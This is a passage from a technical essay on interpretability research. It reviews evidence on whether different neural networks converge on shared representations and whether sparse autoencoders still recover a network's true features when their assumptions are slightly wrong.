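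Comparing nearest neighbors can miss differences between networks, though. If one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 along a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 300, each item has the same nearest neighbor in both. Two networks may also put a lighthouse next to a harbor for different reasons, one because both are by the sea and the other because both photographs are mostly blue. A match in all the distances would be much stronger evidence. One set of activations would then be a rotated or reflected copy of the other, perhaps shifted, and a dictionary that fits the first would also fit the second after the same transformation.

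Part of any score is luck. If two networks are unrelated, each of $A$'s neighbors has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of also being one of $B$'s, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbors among 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is about 1%. Among a million items, it is 0.001%. The test also becomes harder as the set grows. In a small set, the ten nearest captions to one about a lighthouse may include any building near water, because nothing closer is available. In a set of a million, all ten may be about lighthouses, and two networks overlap only as far as they place the same lighthouses closest.

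### Correcting for width and depth

Another popular measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items instead of looking only at neighbors. Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each item and a column for each channel, and let $Y$ be the same table for the other network. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

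where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly each channel in one network varies with each channel in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives wide networks inflated scores. Unrelated channels correlate slightly by chance, and CKA squares these correlations, so they add up instead of canceling out. For two tables of independent random numbers with $n$ rows (items) and $d$ columns (channels), CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about one half when $n$ and $d$ are both 1,024. Deep networks also get inflated scores, because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

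To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers. Many shuffles show what scores luck can produce. If $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ is the level that lucky scores exceed about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

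For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the design of the 2024 study. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on local neighborhoods.

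This correction is valid, but a correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and Sophisticus's argument depends more on how closely networks agree now than on the trend. It would work if agreement were high and flat, but not if it were rising from a very low level.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because the neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items in a *minimum spanning tree*, the network of links with the shortest total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally grew with capability. Agreement weakened when the shared links also had to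 have similar lengths.

The tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so more than half its links are nearest-neighbor pairs. The length requirement is also strict. A shared link has weight $e^{-|\log r|/\tau}$, where $r$ is the ratio of its normalized lengths in the two models and $\tau$ here sets the strictness. At $\tau = 0.01$, which You and colleagues call moderate, a link that is 10% longer in one model has a weight below 0.0001. Two networks could fail that test and still have very similar concepts.

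### From a thousand items to millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the shared neighborhoods are meaningfully local. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbors in much larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images. For one vision model and one language model, the score with ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbor for every twelve queries. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far above chance, but identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size.

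Agreement held steady when the neighborhoods grew with the collection, so that each contained the nearest 1% of items, or 150,000 neighbors in the largest collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items is also about 1%, so the original scores and the ones that held up after calibration measured agreement on broad categories. In a small collection, both models place a car near another car. In a large one, they may sensibly choose different neighbors, with the vision model finding a car in the same pose and the language model finding a caption about the same make.

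Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections, so the measure alone can't explain the fall. A better objection is that captions leave out most of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that agreement can't exceed the information that two kinds of input share, and they found that agreement rose with more detailed captions. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, and agreement leveled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

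They also used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which measures how similarly two networks rank the distances between pairs of items. Vision models from different families scored about 0.82. Vision-language pairs reached 51–58% of the vision models' level on RSA, compared with 83–92% on CKA, which gives more weight to the strongest patterns of variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept just the three strongest patterns in each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55.

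They also found that among images of a single category, such as one breed of dog, vision-language agreement reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, a smaller gap than for the full set of images. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that networks share coarse structure and disagree about the details. The models may also differ in how they relate the coarse structure to the details.

The predicted trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models, including many released after the 2024 study. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the old trend, and agreement with vision models seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when they used the older measures of language prediction and common sense. They scaled up only the language models, so we don't know what would happen if language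 and vision models improved together.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" qualifies its claim for inputs that contain different information, and its proof applies only when the inputs contain the same information. Koepke and colleagues' results show that this limit matters in practice.

Interpretability researchers mostly want to apply what they learn about one language model to another, and here the results are more encouraging. Six language models from several families arranged captions within a category in very similar ways, with RSA scores of 0.94–0.98. Sophisticus could reasonably say that this is all the convergence he needs. But the models also had overlapping training text, similar architectures and similar training methods, which could explain the agreement. Comparing vision models with language models removes some of these shared causes, and much of the fine-grained agreement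 disappears.

### Agreement about inputs, disagreement about answers

Two models might arrange their inputs in the same way but use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

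These are raw scores, and each group had only slightly more than 200 problems, while the models have thousands of channels. Random matrices with 200 rows and 3,000 columns would score about 0.94. The absolute scores are therefore not very informative, but the difference between the groups is more credible because neighbor overlap showed it too.

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this holds up, researchers could transfer findings about how models read a problem, but not about how they reach an answer. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop.

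Usama and Chang's most surprising result is that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and higher neighbor overlap. They conclude that training pushes models apart from a common starting point. A less dramatic explanation is that an untrained transformer still mixes its input in a standard way, so prompts with similar words may stay close together. On either explanation, a high similarity score is not enough to show that two networks have learned the same thing.

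Usama and Chang trained classifiers to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. On those models, the classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a less restrictive version of the test. The shared signal is weak, so these results are limited evidence on their own. But they illustrate a risk for tools that read activations, which may find the same concept in two networks even when neither uses it much.

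### Matching features between models

None of these measures compares individual concepts. To do that, researchers could train an SAE on each of two models, run the same text through both, and look for features that are active on the same words. If most features in one SAE closely matched a feature in the other, this would look like direct evidence for a shared ontology.

But the SAEs themselves could create part of the match. Two SAEs with the same L1 penalty may both merge two concepts that usually occur together into one entry, and the merged entries will match almost perfectly even though neither network has such a feature. Shuffling the text, as Gröger and colleagues shuffle captions, wouldn't expose the problem, because both entries respond to the same passages.

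*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) identifies a more general version of this problem. Most recent methods for extracting concepts or aligning representations implicitly assume that the data come from a shared underlying process, and dictionary methods also assume that this process is sparse. A study that uses such a method to look for shared sparse concepts therefore assumes part of its conclusion, and one that trains a single dictionary on both networks assumes even more.

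A poor match would be ambiguous too, since SAEs trained on the *same* network can disagree. Networks may also represent the same information at different scales. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) distinguishes the neighbors that two models already share from those they share only after researchers fit a linear map from one model to the other. The maps revealed additional agreement, but they stretched some directions much more than others. Such differences in scale would affect SAEs, because an L1 penalty removes weak features. A concept strong in one network and weak in another might appear in only one of the two dictionaries.

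Better controls could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could use tools with different assumptions on the two networks, or check how many matches they get from untrained networks. They could also change a matched feature in each network and see whether the outputs change in the same way, which would test whether the networks use that feature.

Some evidence avoids the dictionary problem. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. These neurons were found without an SAE, so they can't be artifacts of a sparsity penalty, and they show that some units recur across networks. But the search selects only neurons that match, and most of a network's concepts may not have a neuron of their own.

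### What the networks have in common

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what networks are converging toward. The main explanations for their agreement make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the learner or the data, so anyone who wants to change how networks learn needs to know why they agree.

| Source of the agreement | If the learner changes | If the data change |
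|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Agreement should survive if the learner is still capable | Agreement should survive if the data still reveal that structure |
| Co-occurrence in the data | Agreement should survive if the objective still rewards learning it | Agreement depends on whether the same things still occur together |
| Human choices about what to record | Agreement can survive | Agreement may disappear |
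| Shared architecture, objective or optimizer | Agreement may disappear | Agreement may survive |

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical version of the co-occurrence explanation. They imagine a world made of discrete events, which networks can observe through pictures, words or some other medium. A *contrastive* learner trains by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. Under suitable conditions, its best representation $f$ satisfies

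$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The left side is the dot product of the representations of observations $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of $a$ and $b$, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If two things each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 1.6.

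If every event has exactly one picture and one description, any two pictures must co-occur as often as their descriptions do. Learners that see only pictures and learners that see only words then arrive at the same dot products between their representations. In a real example, Huh and colleagues arranged colors by which ones appear near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colors.

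This is probably the clearest account of how text and images could lead to the same representation, but it doesn't give Sophisticus a full ontology. Rotating the whole representation leaves the dot products unchanged, so they don't determine which directions stand for concepts. Co-occurrence also leaves out important relations. For example, it connects umbrellas with rain but doesn't indicate that rain causes people to carry umbrellas.

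*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't itself a representation. The co-occurrence account partly answers this objection, since the formula describes a particular representation *of* some facts about the distribution, though these facts are much narrower than "reality".

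*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*, which concerns what any shared representation is about. Suppose a network has a feature that responds to horses and also, on dark nights, to cows. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse, or cow on a dark night". Correlations can't settle which, and finding the same feature in another network doesn't help. The paper suggests looking at how networks use their representations in tasks. The problem has practical consequences for interpretability, because a researcher who labels the feature "horse" will wrongly predict how the network behaves when the input is a cow on a dark night.

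The agreement may also come from how people choose and describe what networks are trained on. Photographers choose subjects that interest them and use cameras that record roughly the light we can see. Writers describe many of the same subjects in categories that people find useful. Two networks trained on these photographs and texts could agree because both learned how humans divide up the world. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support for this view. It compares 58 models across three kinds of data, using a measure that can give different results depending on which model comes first, and finds that other representations move toward language more than the reverse. It concludes that networks are converging on structure that language imposes on experience, but presents its account of the mechanism as an interpretation, not a proof.

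This explanation weakens the case that an alien would share our concepts, but it is less of a problem for Sophisticus. He can train a network with a different architecture on the same human text, and if that text contains the shared ontology, the new network can still learn it.

Changing the training objective can reduce convergence. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks learned about one artificial world, a set of cities with known coordinates, through seven geometric tasks. The form of their representations depended on the task, and training on several tasks made the representations more similar. This supports the idea that broad training encourages convergence, but it also shows that training on data from the same world is not enough to ensure it.

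*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) strengthens the case that the training objective matters. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns to predict its representation of one view from its representation of another. The paper proves that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the paired views always show the same scene. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, because the learner has to keep the information that both views share.

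In the paper's experiments, a text JEPA needed about 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same data to reach a similar level of agreement with vision models. With 900 million samples it scored 0.184, higher than language models with over 70 billion parameters. The score is still modest, but the comparison suggests that the usual language-model objective is an inefficient way to produce shared representations. A designer could perhaps choose an objective that makes convergence more likely, which would be good news for Sophisticus. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and fundamental physics, reports another proof of perfect convergence, by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang. As with JEPAs, the proof helps only if the network meets its conditions.

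Shared architecture is hard to rule out as a cause of the similarity between models. The vision and language models in the main cross-modal comparison were all transformers, although the earlier comparison of 78 vision models also included convolutional networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware could push AI systems toward similar designs. The results for untrained models show how much similarity a shared design can produce without learning.

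The order in which a network learns things may also affect which concepts it ends up with, because what it learns early affects what is easy for it to learn next. A network that first learns to separate French from English may then learn to recognize questions in each language, while one that first learns to recognize questions may later divide them by language. The two networks could make the same predictions using different internal concepts. Usama and Chang cite a mathematical result that networks can behave alike without having similar representations. Networks produced by evolutionary search can also have the same outputs as networks trained by gradient descent but very different internal structures.

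A preference for simple solutions might erase some of these differences. The six language models agree closely even though different model families don't start from the same weights or see the same text in the same order. This suggests that the preference does erase some differences, at least for networks that learn in similar ways, but it doesn't show that networks would still agree if their training differed more. In weight-sparse training, for example, the concepts that remain may depend on what the network learned before most of its connections were removed.

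The most useful explanation for Sophisticus is that the shared ontology comes from the data, whether the data reflect the world itself or human descriptions of it. Such an ontology could survive a change of architecture if the network remained capable and its objective still rewarded learning the same structure. Agreement between vision and language models makes this plausible for broad categories. The finer agreement among language models might also come from the data, or it might come from their shared architecture and training methods, which a training constraint could disrupt.

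To tell these apart, researchers would need to train ordinary and constrained networks on the same text, then check whether the same concepts have the same effects in both. An attack that transferred from sparse models to dense ones provides a little evidence of this kind.

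## When a slightly wrong assumption still finds the right concepts

Even if networks converge, Sophisticus still needs the tolerance premise. Whether a slightly wrong guess finds a network's concepts depends on the method and the kind of error. For simple methods, we can work out the answer on paper.

### What counts as close

We write a network's activation as $x = \sum_i z_i f_i$, with feature directions $f_i$ and strengths $z_i \ge 0$. A tool recovers these exactly if its directions and strengths match them up to order and scale.

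Researchers score approximate recovery in several ways. One score is the cosine between a feature's direction and the nearest dictionary entry, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Another is the *F1 score*, which compares when the feature and the entry are active. It is 1 if they are always active together and lower if one is sometimes active without the other.

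A class of models is *identifiable* if no two models in it produce the same data, apart from harmless differences. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution of data under model $\theta$, this means

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta'$$

where $\sim$ means "equal up to order and scale". This definition assumes that the true model belongs to the class. If the researcher's guess excludes the true model, as it usually will in interpretability, identifiability alone guarantees nothing.

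A design can be close to the truth in its assumption, in its loss, or in the concepts it finds. Sophisticus needs a close assumption to lead to close concepts. Getting from the assumption to the loss is easy. Let $L(D)$ be the loss that the right assumption would give a dictionary $D$, and let $\tilde{L}(D)$ be the loss that the researcher uses. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $D^*$ minimizes $L$ and $\tilde{D}$ minimizes $\tilde{L}$, then

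$$L(\tilde{D}) \;\le\; \tilde{L}(\tilde{D}) + \epsilon \;\le\; \tilde{L}(D^*) + \epsilon \;\le\; L(D^*) + 2\epsilon$$

So the researcher's dictionary is also nearly the best one under the right assumption. But it has the right concepts only if *every* dictionary with a nearly optimal loss resembles the true one. If a very different dictionary has almost as low a loss, a tiny error in the assumption may be enough to make it the one the researcher finds.

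### A parent and a child

Suppose a network has a *parent* feature, "dog", which is active on 20% of inputs, and a *child* feature, "poodle", which is active on 5% of inputs, always together with the parent. Their directions, $p$ and $c$, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when active. Then 80% of inputs activate neither feature, 15% give the activation $p$, and 5% give $p + c$.

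A dictionary with the entries $p$ and $c$ reconstructs every input perfectly. The average number of active entries per input is

$$0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.25$$

If we replace $c$ with $p + c$, an input with a poodle needs only this one entry, so the average falls to $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$. Reconstruction is still perfect, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss if the design penalizes the number of active entries with any positive weight $\lambda$.

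A smaller $\lambda$ doesn't help. With no penalty, the two dictionaries have equal loss, and any penalty, however small, gives the wrong one a lower loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the difference in loss goes to zero, but the dictionaries' concepts remain just as different.

The L1 penalty is also lower for the wrong dictionary, but by a smaller margin. A combined entry of length 1 needs strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is $0.15 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.22$, compared with 0.25 for the true pair.

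How bad the wrong dictionary looks depends on the score. The combined entry is active on exactly the right inputs, so a researcher would correctly label it "poodle", but its cosine with the true direction is only 0.71. The parent entry has exactly the right direction but misses a quarter of the inputs that contain a dog, for an F1 score of 0.86. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it most would see dogs and might never notice the missing poodles. If the network had a feature for every breed, and the dictionary combined each one with the parent, the "dog" entry would never be active.

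Now suppose the two features are independent, with the same frequencies as before. The parent appears alone on 19% of inputs, the child appears alone on 4%, and both appear on 1%. The entries $p$ and $p+c$ can no longer reconstruct every input, because producing $c$ by itself would require subtracting $p$, and strengths can't be negative. The true pair has the lowest penalty of all the two-entry dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly, with 0.25 active entries per input, so minimizing the same arbitrary penalty now recovers the right concepts.

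But researchers don't know how many features a network has, and they often give an SAE many entries. With a third entry, training can add $p + c$ to the true pair. Inputs with both features then need one active entry instead of two, which lowers the average to 0.24. The dictionary keeps both true directions but gains a concept that the network doesn't have, and the child's entry doesn't activate on a fifth of the child's occurrences.

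These examples also depend on every strength being exactly 1. If strengths vary, $p+c$ fits an input exactly only when both features are equally strong. Otherwise a perfect reconstruction needs a second entry, so the combination saves nothing under a penalty on the count. Under an L1 penalty it still saves something. If the parent has strength $s$ and the child has a smaller strength $t$, then

$$s\,p + t\,c \;=\; t\,(p+c) + (s-t)\,p$$

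With entries of length 1, the right side has an L1 norm of $\sqrt{2}\,t + (s-t)$, about $0.59\,t$ lower than the true pair's $s+t$. So choosing the L1 norm, which Wentworth criticized, can determine whether a blend scores better than the network's own features.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this failure *feature absorption*. They prove that it lowers the loss by considering a series of dictionaries in which the child's entry contains a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction. All of these dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. If the parent and child appear together on a share $p_{11}$ of inputs, and the parent appears alone on a share $p_{10}$, the L1 cost is

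$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

With the frequencies in the dog example, this falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so gradient descent can go downhill all the way from the true dictionary to the wrong one. Part of the drop comes from the proof letting the child's entry grow longer as it absorbs the parent. With entries of length 1, the value falls only to 0.22, but it still falls along the whole path.

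Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four entries on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the child's entry absorbed the parent's direction, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. This gives Sophisticus some support, since the damage was confined to the features that broke the assumption. The damage was also only partial when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's entry then still responded to inputs with both features, at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

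The same thing happens in real language models. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, one entry seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A separate entry for "short" contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, the entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. This is a serious problem for the tolerance premise, because many concepts are nested inside broader ones.

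### The wrong number of active concepts

A sparsity penalty always rewards an SAE for using fewer entries. With a fixed budget, as in TopK, the SAE gains little by using fewer entries once the budget is large enough, but the researcher has to guess how large that is.

To see what a slightly wrong guess does, take the independent parent and child again and allow one active entry per input. This is nearly right, since only 1% of inputs contain both features. With the true pair, those inputs lose one feature each, so the average squared error is 0.01. Now tilt the child's entry toward the parent by an angle $\theta$, so that it can stand in for both. The average error becomes

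$$0.04 \sin^2\theta + 0.01\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the added error on inputs that contain only the child, and for small angles it grows with $\theta^2$. The second term is the error on inputs that contain both, which falls in proportion to $\theta$. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the total error, so the true dictionary isn't a local optimum. The best angle is about 13 degrees, which reduces the error from 0.010 to 0.0076.

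But the resulting concept is close to the right one, with a cosine of 0.97, and it gets closer as the assumption becomes more accurate. If the two features overlapped on only 0.1% of inputs, the best tilt would be about one degree. Here a nearly right assumption leads to nearly right concepts, as Sophisticus expects. With the parent and child, by contrast, shrinking the penalty didn't bring the concepts any closer to the right ones.

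Larger errors do much more damage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on an average input. They varied the SAE's L0, the average number of active entries. At 11, the SAE recovered the true features. At 18 it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly, and at 5 every entry was a mixture. They also built a dictionary from the true features and gave it an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained, mixed dictionary. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and on that test they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

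In a smaller experiment with an average of two active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true dictionary and set the L0 to 1.8. Training moved the dictionary away from the true one, and they prove that this happens in general when the L0 is too low. Each entry gained a small amount of any feature that tended to appear with its own, and a small negative amount of any feature that tended not to. This is likely because an SAE's constant term can supply the average amount of the features that the L0 leaves out, and each entry then adjusts that average up or down. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, the entry for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, which makes no sense as part of a concept.

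Guessing too high is sometimes safer than guessing too low, but it can also prevent recovery. In the experiment with 50 features, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment on artificial data in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of features with a budget of 20 and only 23.4% with a budget of 50. In the same experiment, a method that relies on assumptions about how often features are active recovered 100% of them with full coverage of the frequencies and 3.9% with the wrong coverage. These errors may not have been small, but they show how much recovery can depend on one setting.

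Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a way to check the L0 without knowing the true features. Mixed entries share components, so their directions overlap more than those of correct entries. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In real networks the minimum can be broad, and they recommend the check mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

### What the general theorems tolerate

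All these examples assume that features combine by addition and that few are active at once. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues prove that when data come from several independent hidden variables, a method given only the data can't learn to represent each variable separately without further assumptions.

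Two independent variables with standard bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions show the problem. Call them $z_1$ and $z_2$. The mixtures

$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent and have the same distributions. No amount of data can show whether the world contains the original variables or the mixtures. The theorem covers any independent variables with smooth enough distributions, using more complicated mixtures. A later version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), expects a similar result for dependent variables. But as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, the theorem ignores whatever structure real data may have, and this structure may favor one solution over another.

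Sparsity is one such structure. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are usually zero and rarely active together, then whenever one of them is active, both mixtures are active too. We can therefore tell from the data which pair is sparse. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any sparsity-constrained method that reconstructs the data must find the original dictionary.

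Recovering the right concepts requires that no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries give the same activation. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, fail this condition for $k=2$ if strengths can be negative, because the first two add up to the reverse of the third. The data must also include enough different examples. This is harder when a child concept never appears without its parent, because the data then lacks the inputs that would separate the two.

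Later work makes these guarantees more practical. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) allows noisy measurements and finds that uniqueness and stability are typical of sparse dictionary learning. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that when the codes are random and sparse, the number of samples needed to determine the answer grows only slightly faster than the number of dimensions. These results tolerate noise and limited data, but not a false assumption about how the data arise, which is the kind of error Sophisticus needs to survive.

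Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) study this kind of error in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, and begin by warning that some identifiability theorems fail under the slightest misspecification. Some theorems, for example, assume that the function mixing the hidden variables is piecewise linear, or made up of flat pieces. But flat pieces can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including a wrong function that generates the same data as the right one. So the true function may be identifiable in theory even though a completely different one fits the data almost perfectly.

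Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with a variational autoencoder, which learns a probabilistic model of its data. They started it at the true solution to such a problem, and training moved it to a simpler, wrong one.

Other assumptions fail more gracefully. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is a standard method for recovering independent hidden variables $s$ from a linear mixture $As$. Suppose that the mixture is slightly non-linear:

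$$x = As + \eta\, h(s)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the error in the assumption. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure recovery with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each hidden variable with a recovered one and averages the absolute correlations between them. They prove that for small enough $\eta$,

$$\text{MCC} \ge 1 - C\eta^2$$

for some constant $C$. Halving the error in the assumption cuts the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter. They prove a similar bound for mixtures that curve but nearly preserve distances over short ranges.

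This theorem is a formal version of the tolerance premise and some of the best support Sophisticus has, but it doesn't transfer easily to language models. $C$ could be large, and nobody knows its value for a real network. The theorem allows no more hidden variables than observed dimensions, which excludes superposition. It also requires the variables to be independent. Concepts such as "dog" and "poodle" are far from independent, and Buchholz and Schölkopf don't consider errors in that assumption.

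### A theorem for dictionaries that are too small

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studies a situation much closer to that of an SAE. It assumes that a network has $M$ *atomic* features, possibly more than it has dimensions, and that each activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them. It also assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs together at many different strengths. Under these assumptions, any dictionary needs at least $K$ active entries for some activations, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active entries for some.

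No SAE is likely to have exactly $M$ entries, so their main theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all but the $m$ most common features. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ entries and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It then recovers feature $i$, in both direction and activity, whenever

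$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ depends on how closely the entry must match but not on the size of the dictionary. This supplies the step that was missing earlier, from a nearly optimal loss to nearly right concepts, at least for common features. The guarantee is modest. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of $m$. In simulations the dictionaries recovered far more.

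The theorem still holds with imperfect training, a dictionary of the wrong size, and data in which some topics are unusually common. It assumes that the researcher has the right $K$, although the simulations suggest some leeway, and it does not apply unless activations are sums of directions. It also requires that each feature sometimes appear without any given other feature, which rules out a child feature that always appears with its parent.

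A further theorem guarantees entries that are active on nearly the right inputs for both parents and children, but it doesn't guarantee their directions. This result differs from feature absorption because the assumptions are different. Peng and colleagues fix the budget at the right level, so using fewer entries has no benefit. They also allow the child to be stronger than the parent. If "poodle" has strength 2 and "dog" has strength 1, the combined entry at strength 2 adds too much "dog", and a separate "dog" entry can't subtract the excess because its strength can't be negative.

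Their experiments on two text-embedding models (networks that turn a passage into a single list of numbers) fit this account fairly well. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary. In some cases, an entry for a parent got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same budget of active entries as the largest ones, so too small a budget may have been the main cause. If researchers can find the right setting, absorption looks more like the result of a wrong setting than a fundamental limit. However, Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE probably wouldn't be enough to fix it.

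### A map flexible enough to find anything

Researchers could try a more flexible tool if rigid assumptions miss concepts, but a flexible enough tool will find whatever they look for.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against explanations unrelated to a model's internal workings. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. To test one variable, they run the network on one input, replace the activations that stand for the variable with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output measures how faithful the algorithm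 is, so an explanation can be approximately right.

A wrong concept can still get a high score, however. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the "dog" direction is present, and a researcher tests the "dog" entry from the dictionary that had absorbed "dog" into "poodle". The entry misses every poodle, but with random pairs of inputs, about 91% of swaps would still give the predicted answer. Swapping something irrelevant would score 68%, because most inputs contain no dog.

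Researchers usually make the map linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful map can match any network to any algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from finding a match this way.

A layer of a language model may retain enough information to reconstruct the whole passage. A powerful map could then reconstruct the passage and compute the value of any variable in the proposed algorithm. The value would appear to have been stored in the network, and the researcher would attribute the map's computation to the network.

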